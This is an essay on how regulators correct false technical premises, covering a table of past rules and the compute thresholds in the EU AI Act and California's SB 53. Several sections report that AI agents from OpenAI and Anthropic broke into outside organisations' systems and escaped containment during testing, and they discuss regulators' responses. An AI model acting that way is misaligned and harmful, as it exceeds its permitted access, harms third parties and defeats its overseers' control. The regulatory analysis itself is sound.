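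Two companies' test figures are comparable only if both models were tested on the same text and neither was trained on it. A legal limit based on such figures would therefore need a shared, secret collection of test material and someone to look after it. To check a company's figure, a regulator would have to run the company's unfinished model on that material, whereas it can check a compute figure by asking the chips' owner.

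## Which correction channels worked, and how long they took

Neither California nor the EU has yet changed its compute threshold for AI models. Officials, judges and lawmakers have had much longer to deal with the older rules, and have at least partly corrected many of their false premises. The table gives the correction lag for each premise, counted to December 2026 where nobody has changed the rule. The first four rows cover drafts, and the rest texts that took effect.

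| Premise | Adopted | First documented objection | Corrected | Channel | Correction lag | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets are calmer if orders must last half a second (EU) | Draft, March 2012 | August 2012, economists | May 2014 | Expert review, then talks between EU institutions | Under 2 years | Nothing |
| Source code shows how a trading program will behave (US) | Draft, December 2015 | 2016, comment letters | June 2020 | Public comments, then new commissioners | About 4 years | Nothing |
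| A list of techniques can identify AI (EU) | Draft, April 2021 | 2021, researchers and governments | 2024 | Legislative negotiation | About 3 years | Doubt about simple statistics |
| Every AI system has one intended purpose (EU) | Draft, April 2021 | By 2022, national governments | 2024, in part | Legislative negotiation | About 2 years | Purpose still largely decides what is high-risk |
| Imitating a driver sets a driverless car apart (Nevada) | 2011 | April 2011, a legal scholar | 2012 by agency, 2013 by statute | Agency rule, then legislature | 11 months, then 2 years | Nothing |
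| Chips with slow connections are little use for training (US) | October 2022 | November 2022, a redesigned chip | October 2023 | Interim final rule | 11 months | Chips with fast memory escaped until 2025 |
| Diverting a program is a sign of intrusion (41 states) | December 2013 | July 2014, engineers | December 2017, in part | Comments on a US draft, then renegotiation | 3 years 5 months | The old definition, with exemptions |
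| A powerful computer is a single machine (US) | 1991 | December 2000, congressional auditors | April 2006, in part | Agency rule | 5 years 4 months | Buyers can still link smaller computers |
| Strong encryption will stay inside the border (US) | 1992 | October 1993, testimony to Congress | January 2000 | Agency rule | 6 years 3 months | Reporting duties, and weak settings in software until 2015 |
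| Permission separates ordinary users from hackers (US) | 1986 | 2003, a law professor | 2021 | Supreme Court | 18 years | Doubt about written policies |
| Old email needs less protection (US) | 1986 | 2007, appeals judges | 2010, in four states | Appeals court | 3 years there, 19 so far elsewhere | The 180-day line |
| Automatic diallers generate their own numbers (US) | 1991 | 2003, the FCC | No | FCC reading, which the Supreme Court rejected | 23 years so far | The whole definition |
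| People will copy digital music onto tape (US) | 1992 | 1998, record companies | No | Lawsuit, which failed | 28 years so far | The whole definition |
| Passwords become less safe with age (US) | 1997 | 2017, NIST | No | None | 9 years so far | The FDA's rule |
| A click on each site shows an informed choice (EU) | 2009 | 2008, privacy researchers | No | Proposals of 2017 and 2025 | 18 years so far | Consent banners |
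| Every non-essential cookie threatens privacy (EU) | 2009 | 2012, data protection authorities | No | Proposals of 2017 and 2025 | 14 years so far | Consent for visitor counts |
| Training compute picks out the riskiest models (EU, California) | 2024 and 2025 | 2024, researchers and California's governor | No | None yet | 2 years so far | Both thresholds |

### Errors in drafts

Errors caught in drafts still took years to correct. The CFTC took four years to give up its plan for source code, and the EU took three to drop its list of AI techniques. But these corrections were easy to carry out, because no trading firm had reprogrammed its computers for the half-second rule and no bank had sorted its software by technique. The encryption limits, however, had been in force, and the weak settings they led to remained in software long after repeal.

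American companies never had to comply with the 2013 definition of intrusion software because it was only a draft in the United States, while the countries that had already put it into effect saw little reason to reopen it.

### Who could change the text

Rules in force changed fastest when the responsible body could act alone. The Commerce Department could rewrite its chip limits without anyone else's agreement, and Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles could interpret the state's law in its own regulation. Each change took eleven months. By contrast, Congress has corrected none of the four federal statutes, and the only relief has come from courts.

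Advisers always needed someone else to act. The National Research Council recommended loosening encryption limits in 1996, and the Commerce Department lifted them more than three years later. Congress's auditors waited over five years for a new measure of computer speed, and Europe's data protection authorities are still waiting for the exemption they suggested in 2012. The economists who criticised the half-second rule were more successful, but they too needed lawmakers to drop it.

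Rules that many jurisdictions share seem to change more slowly. After the United States asked to change the intrusion software controls, the other Wassenaar members took 21 months to agree to a broad revision. But the number of jurisdictions cannot be the main cause of delay, because the two longest lags in the table are for American statutes, which no other country has a say in.

### Who lost from the error

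An error can last even when hardly anybody profits from it, as the 29-year-old rule forcing password changes shows. The cookie rule fits the more expected pattern, in which an organised interest profits from the error, since advertisers and suppliers of consent software had reasons to prefer it to a browser signal. Computer makers, another organised interest, had apparently bargained for the exclusion that later protected the Rio player.

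It seems to matter more whether somebody with money or authority loses. Software companies lost sales because of the encryption limits, security firms expected to need hundreds of extra licences, and trading firms feared for their code. The chip limits hurt the government that had written them. People who receive unwanted calls or click through banners lose a little each time, and few will hire a lawyer over it.

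Correction channels have worked better against rules that covered too much than against rules that covered too little. Businesses or their allies pushed for most of the successful corrections, usually to escape a burden. The exceptions are the chip limits, the court ruling on email and the duties for general-purpose AI models, which all extended control or protection.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

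Seventeen rows are too few for statistics, and they are not a fair sample. Lawyers and journalists write about errors that caused trouble. If an official noticed a mistake and fixed it the same month, probably nobody wrote about it, so the typical lag may be much shorter than the lags in the table. Recent rules have also had less time to be corrected.

The starting dates are uncertain too. Earlier objections may exist for several rows, and choosing a different starting event changes the length of time. For supercomputers, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years of ineffective controls, starting in the late 1990s, when engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters. The table counts five years, starting with the auditors' report.

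People also dispute whether some of these rules, including the encryption limits, the cookie rule's focus on storage and the plan for trading algorithms, rested on errors. The tape recorder law rested on a wrong forecast, and the premises about email and automatic diallers were reasonable at first. Without the disputed and outdated cases, the contrast between agency rules and federal statutes would depend on a single statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

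### What public comments change

Wider research can test some of these patterns, and the largest body of it concerns notice and comment. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match comments with the provisions they addressed. Among comments matched to provisions that an agency later rewrote, the agency borrowed wording directly from 11 per cent and paraphrased another 12 per cent. For provisions that the agency added, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. Human reviewers confirmed 80 per cent of a sample of the direct borrowings.

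Those figures cover only provisions that changed. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) also examined provisions that stayed the same, in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions concerned obligations on which nobody had commented, so the agency must often have had other reasons for making them. Fan and Yao also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no matching change in the rule.

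According to Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, agencies make a change more than half the time when a comment asks for clearer wording, and much less often when it asks for a different policy. Agencies answer objections to a rule's legal basis in detail but seldom change the policy in response. This suggests that comments are well suited to correcting technical errors that an agency can fix by revising a definition while keeping its aim. The 2015 comments on intrusion software were of this kind, since many commenters supported the rule's purpose.

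None of these studies measures whether the agencies were right. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies rejected, on average, 35 per cent of the comments they answered, but the rejected advice may have been good or bad.

Some of the rules most likely to contain a technical premise can also skip notice and comment. Export limits on encryption, computers and chips can all come under the exception for military and foreign affairs functions, one of several exceptions that the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) lists.

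### Whose comments count

Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while others did not. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and several colleagues later examined over 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The abstract of their paper, *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, states that wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success in changing what agencies wrote. They concluded that the inequality "runs much deeper than previously appreciated", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*.

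*Lobbying with Lawyers* finds that when the Federal Reserve announced a rule, the shares of banks that had commented on it tended to do better than those of banks that had not. The paper estimates the total gain at $7 billion and links it to the ability to hire legal experts. But share prices reflect what investors expected, and banks may choose to comment on the rules they have most to gain from.

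Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Allowing for comment length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

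This is less reassuring than it seems, because it rests on citation counts, which don't measure influence. A company's most useful evidence is often a fact about its own work. VMware's account of how its engineers had fixed a flaw, for example, needed no citation. Regulators also depend on companies for unpublished facts, such as how much computation it took to train a model.

Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments. They also asked language models to write comments on 558 past proposals, and most of the models sided more often with government and industry commenters than with labour unions. If the agencies' tools lean the same way, the agencies could miss objections from unions.

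### Advisory bodies

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office produced about 750 studies and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Admirers found them balanced and authoritative, while critics complained that they took too long for the pace of legislation, sometimes showed bias and duplicated other agencies' work.

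The office was open when Congress passed all four of the federal statutes in the table, between 1986 and 1992. It had published a study of home copying in 1989, three years before Congress based a royalty scheme on digital tape. Having an expert body was not enough to prevent faulty statutes, but the table would not show any bad definition that the office persuaded a committee to drop. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* credits the office's reports with a clear and identifiable effect only occasionally, about as one would expect of a body that could only advise.

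Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took over part of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

Several European parliaments have similar bodies. The European Parliament has had a technology assessment panel since 1987, so it was available when members voted for cookie consent in 2009 and the half-second rule in 2012. Britain and Germany set up parliamentary offices around 1990. These bodies have no vote, which makes them easy to cut, and Denmark's parliament stopped funding its Board of Technology in the early 2010s. The board continued as a private foundation. The British Foresight review may have had more effect because the government that requested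 it was itself negotiating the law.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Lawmakers can also require a review of a rule after a few years. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered more than 1,300 reviews that nine US agencies completed from 2001 to 2006. When a law or presidential order required the review, the agency usually concluded that nothing needed to change. Reviews that agencies chose to start led to action more often, since officials could begin one when a problem appeared.

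"No change" does not always mean that officials were careless. The Agricultural Marketing Service changed nothing after 11 required reviews, but in nine of them it explained that it had already amended the rules many times during the ten years before the review. *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review*, from the think tank American Action Forum, is more critical and says the ten-year reviews are often "a check-the-box exercise". Pérez and Prasad (2020) cite research that blames weak incentives, scarce resources and difficult methods. GAO adds that agencies cannot always change a rule without new legislation, so even a good review may end as a recommendation to Congress.

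The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* found review clauses in 32 of 34 recent EU laws, but the clauses often did not make clear what the Commission had to examine. Parliament and Council seldom responded to the finished reviews, and the Commission did not always use them when it prepared new proposals.

A sunset clause, which gives a law an expiry date, at least forces a decision. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2017) found that most temporary laws in Israel expired, contrary to a common belief that legislatures always renew them, but found little connection between temporary laws and better regulation. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that Australia's parliament would decide whether to renew special questioning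 and detention powers on political grounds, whatever the official reviewer reported.

American states began passing sunset laws for their agencies in 1976. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes an early burst of reform, after which agencies learned to survive the reviews and the process became routine. It associates the laws with a rise of about 27 per cent in income per person within ten years, which is hard to believe and becomes much smaller when the researchers leave out poorly matched states. The account of how reviews became routine is more credible and matches what GAO saw in federal agencies.

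An expiry date is also a crude way to correct a false premise, because the rest of the law lapses too. If the cookie rule had been set to expire in 2019 unless the EU renewed it, advertisers could have ended the consent requirement altogether by blocking renewal.

### Whether easy correction helps the powerful

That example raises a serious objection to making rules easier to change. If expertise costs money, the parties best able to show that a rule is mistaken are often the companies it restricts. They can describe a sound rule as a technical error, pay for a study that supports them and return every few years until an official agrees. A slow process protects good rules from this, though it also protects bad ones.

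Privacy groups blame lobbying for the removal of the EU's browser signal for cookies. If they are right, companies defeated a correction in ordinary legislative negotiations, where many governments had to agree. The difficult procedure gave the signal's opponents more chances to stop it, so slowness did not protect the public in this case.

The limits on chip exports support the objection better. The freedom that let the Commerce Department close a gap quickly in 2023 also let the government reverse its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months in 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it. Nobody had to show that the premise was false, and the H20's fast memory was as useful for running AI models in July as in April. The government may have had good diplomatic or commercial reasons, but the reversal was a change of policy rather than a correction.

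One option is to require officials to distinguish factual corrections from policy changes. An agency could have to state which factual assumption it now considers wrong, publish the evidence and invite others to check it. Outsiders could check EFF's claims about DES and dispute the cookie study that Google had commissioned because both were public. A government could still change its policy, but it would have to admit that it was doing so.

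Another response is to help the weaker side take part. Scholars Strategy Network recommends citizen audits and proxy advocacy, in which someone represents people who could not take part. Governments could also bring in independent engineers, as the American delegation did at the Wassenaar talks. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are more likely to change a rule when a coalition of different kinds of organisations comments on it. Companies, privacy groups and academics all opposed the encryption limits, which may help explain why the limits fell while the autodialer definition survived.

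The Niskanen Center also describes Rachel Augustine Potter's finding that officials under pressure from interest groups write more complicated rules and allow less time for the process. That may keep lobbyists away, but it gives engineers less time to notice that a definition covers the wrong software.

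## How frontier AI laws can be corrected

The laws on frontier AI models include procedures for revising them, unlike the State Department's 1992 limit on encryption keys. The European Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act or bring an individual model under the rules. In California, a state department recommends changes every year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

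### Changing the European threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change this threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

"Shall" suggests that the Commission has a duty to change the threshold, but the article sets no deadline and lets the Commission judge when a change is necessary. The threshold could also move in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, which could justify raising it. The document also mentions adding further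 thresholds.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally takes public comments on a draft for four weeks. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and under *Article 97* either can extend that period by three more. They can block the act but not amend it. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*.

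### Covering a single model

The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold. It must apply criteria in an annex to the Act, including the size of the model and its training data, the cost of training, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The Commission can update these criteria by delegated act. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons.

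A company that knows its model will pass 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission and make any argument for an exception. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), that argument must be based on what the model can do. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The company must show that a model above it does not pose systemic risk, while the Commission must show that a model below it does.

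Regulators can find it hard to learn about dangerous models below the threshold, because the company has no duty to notify anyone. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model of any size. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse.

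Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its own investigative powers began. But it did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of the twelve months.

The panel's main output so far is the questions it contributed to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to list every case in which a model escaped containment and explain what they had changed since. At that meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and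 loss of control, and the Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter to EU leaders, signed by Stuart Russell and others, points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Without that capacity, the Commission may not know that a threshold has stopped working until a company chooses to reveal its figures, as Anthropic did in December.

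### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission can change its guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, without anyone else's agreement. The guidelines show companies how the Commission will enforce the Act, though they do not bind the courts.

A code of practice from the same month describes how makers of these models can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Office can organise a revision of the code without new legislation, so officials can correct it quickly, but they can't use it to cover a model that the Act leaves out. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. Following such standards would give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the Act, which following the code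 does not.

### California's yearly recommendations

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

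Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve" because it requires a yearly report on its definitions. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, the legislature must adopt any update. The legislature could amend the definitions without a report, so the yearly duty adds advice and publicity but no new power.

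The committee expected that the department might recommend a definition based on capabilities instead of compute. The criteria in the law make that less likely. As the California Department of Technology sets them out, it has to consider:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it
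- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can check the result

A FLOP count does well on the last three of the five criteria, while a capability test does badly on all three. None of the five concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The department must separately ensure that the definitions reflect technical developments and the scientific literature, which gives it some discretion, but an official who applies the criteria as written will probably arrive at something close to the existing definition.

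The department collected comments through an online form and planned to review only those received before 1 June 2026. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute came six months after that date and four weeks before the report is due. The law requires the department to assess "recent evidence", so it can still use the disclosure if it has time. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, listed nothing from the department by August 2026.

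### New York and Washington

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, including a revenue threshold of $500 million and lower fines. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

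The amended act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. The department has long written rules for banks and insurers, so it may be better placed than California's Department of Technology to deal with practical problems. But a regulator cannot override a statutory definition unless the statute lets it, so if the approach the two states share is mistaken, both legislatures will have to correct it.

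A federal statute could replace both laws. The Trump administration has pressed states not to regulate AI heavily. In July 2025 it told agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose rules might make the funding less effective (Goodwin 2025). That December, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither step repealed a state law. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted was still a proposal at the end of November 2026. If Congress passed it without overriding state laws, it would still affect California, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition where this fits the purposes of SB 53. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would then become the natural recommendation.

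### A capable model below both thresholds

Suppose that on 15 January 2027, independent testers find that a model on sale in Europe and California can break into company networks as well as the best models can. Its maker trained it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and has never trained a larger one. The model is below both compute thresholds, so the maker has no duty to tell either government about it.

The quickest route in Brussels is for the Commission to designate the model. If the testers went straight to the scientific panel, it might vote for an alert within two weeks. The AI Office would then inform the board of national representatives that advises on the Act and ask the company for documents, which could take three weeks. The company would need a chance to respond before the Commission decides, which could take another three weeks. The Commission could designate the model in mid-March.

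Lowering the threshold would take longer. With a month for drafting, four weeks for comments and three months for objections, a new threshold could apply from mid-June, or from mid-September if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. The lower threshold would also cover every other model between the old and new numbers, even harmless ones.

In California, the department's report for 2027 would have been due two weeks earlier. The next is due on 1 January 2028. If the legislature waited for it and passed an ordinary bill that autumn, the change would take effect on 1 January 2029. If legislators passed an ordinary bill in 2027 without waiting for the report, it would take effect at the start of 2028. They could also pass an urgency bill, which needs two thirds of each house but takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. A new bill normally has to wait 30 days for its first hearing,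 so the earliest a change could take effect is about March.

| Route | Who has to agree | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, designating the model | Commission | March 2027 |
| EU, lowering the threshold | Commission, with no objection from Parliament or the Council | June 2027 |
| California, urgency bill | Two thirds of both houses, and the governor | March 2027 |
| California, ordinary bill | A majority of both houses, and the governor | January 2028 |
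| California, bill after the next yearly report | The same, after the department's advice | January 2029 |
| California, under the earlier draft of SB 53 | Attorney General | Mid-2027 |

The last date leaves time for drafting, 45 days of public comment and a legal review by another state office, which California normally requires for regulations.

All these dates assume that officials start at once and nobody resists. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better guide to the actual pace in Brussels. The break-ins became public in the summer of 2026, and the Commission gained its powers on 2 August. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, which became public in October. More questions followed in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and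 Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month. The Commission has thus taken more than four months to get close to opening a case against two well-known companies over publicised incidents. Designating an obscure company's model would probably take at least half a year.

An urgency bill is a realistic option in California, since the state senate passed its version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. But legislators would struggle to write it. A threshold below 8 × 10^24 operations would be stricter than Europe's and cover many ordinary models, and SB 53 has no equivalent of Europe's power to designate models. Legislators would have to add a capability test or give an official that power, and either would reopen the argument they settled in 2025.

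Designation would impose all of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. In California, by contrast, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would have to produce only the shorter report, and apparently not until it released a new model or substantially modified this one. Until the law changed, California would encourage but not require the company to report serious incidents.

### The premise that risk begins at release

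Product safety law generally applies once a company puts a product on the market, and the AI Act follows this pattern. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Another provision excludes research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions.

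The research exemption in the EU AI Act rests on the premise that a model can't do much harm while it is still in the laboratory. The 2026 break-ins show that this is no longer true, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents when they broke out. Anthropic's agents got into three outside organisations. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, focused on whether the law covers models that escape.

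The Commission has some arguments. A company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. Under the 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and signatories to the code of practice are also expected to assess risks during development. The Commission could also argue that an agent loose on the internet is operating in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and a court might find that it doesn't cover an accident.

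The Commission can't remove the exemption, because the articles that contain it are not among those it may amend by delegated act. Only Parliament and the Council can change them. They can act quickly, as in 2026, when they postponed the high-risk duties within about eight months of the Commission's proposal. The Court of Justice could also narrow the exemption in a ruling, but only after a company had challenged a Commission decision.

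SB 53 depends less on the premise. The committee recognised that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", and the law requires large frontier developers to assess the risk from using their models internally. They must send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see the summaries, because the legislature took internal assessments out of the public reports to satisfy opponents.

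The same round of amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Unauthorised access to a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. This helps explain why California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported. The Department of Technology's yearly advice covers only three definitions, and "critical safety incident" isn't one of them. To change that definition, the legislature would have to act on its own initiative or on advice from elsewhere, such as the governor's expert group.

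### The premise that a model is a fixed product

A model can gain abilities after release through further training, better instructions, or access to tools and other models, whereas a drill's power stays the same after someone buys it. The gains can be large, and most need very little computation.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model that its original maker changes as the same model, so the maker has to keep assessing it. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company doesn't know that total, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold.

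If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that adapts it becomes a provider only if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes 1 per cent of the original computation, which here is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a thirtieth of what the rule requires. With that amount, the company could remove the model's safeguards or train it to find software flaws without becoming its provider. Setting the requirement this high spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary uses from becoming providers. But the rule uses computation as a proxy for how much a model has changed, and the proxy seems worse here than at the 10^25 threshold, where more computation generally means a more capable model.

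This premise is the easiest to correct because the Commission wrote the one-third rule into guidelines and can rewrite it alone. It could, for example, treat a company as a provider if it deliberately removes safeguards. Changing the criteria for designating a model as dangerous would take a delegated act, which the Commission could use to add an indicator for capability gains after release.

SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Each large developer sets its own test for whether a modification is substantial and describes it in its published safety plan. It can change the test at any time if it publishes the revised plan and a justification within 30 days. This lets the test adapt quickly to new techniques, but it also lets companies define their own duties. The Department of Technology could recommend a common test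 as part of the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

### Fixed text or delegated power

One argument for keeping thresholds in the statute is that a company planning a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Another is that elected legislators are answerable for where they set the limit, and changing it requires a public vote. Under the earlier draft of SB 53, the Attorney General would have decided whom the law covered and then sued those who broke it. Opponents reasonably objected to giving one office both jobs.

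Supporters of fixed text also argue that it protects a rule from lobbying. Officials who can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and companies can privately press them to do so, as Nvidia did over chip exports. The Commission could use its power under Article 51 to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, on the ground that 10^25 no longer marks the state of the art. That would exempt dozens of models, and Parliament or the Council would have to organise a majority to stop it.

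SB 53's history weakens this argument, however. The bill's opponents were mostly technology companies and business groups, and removing the Attorney General's power was one of the concessions to them. They apparently expected a fixed definition to suit them better than one the Attorney General could widen. They had some reason to, because a fixed compute limit covers fewer of the capable models as training becomes more efficient, and companies that benefit from this do not need to lobby for a change.

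The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), sent to the governor's earlier expert group, warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. The group's final report went further and advised policymakers to make it possible to replace the measure as well as the number. The AI Act partly allows this, since the Commission can add benchmarks and judge individual models by their abilities. Under SB 53, the legislature would have to amend the law to replace the measure.

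Designation also meets part of the demand for certainty. Most companies can rely on the published number, and the Commission has to justify each exception under published criteria that the company can contest in court. The remaining uncertainty is for makers of unusually capable small models, who can test their models before release so that a designation need not surprise them. But the procedure works only if the Commission is willing to use it, and by early December 2026 it had not announced designating any model below the threshold.
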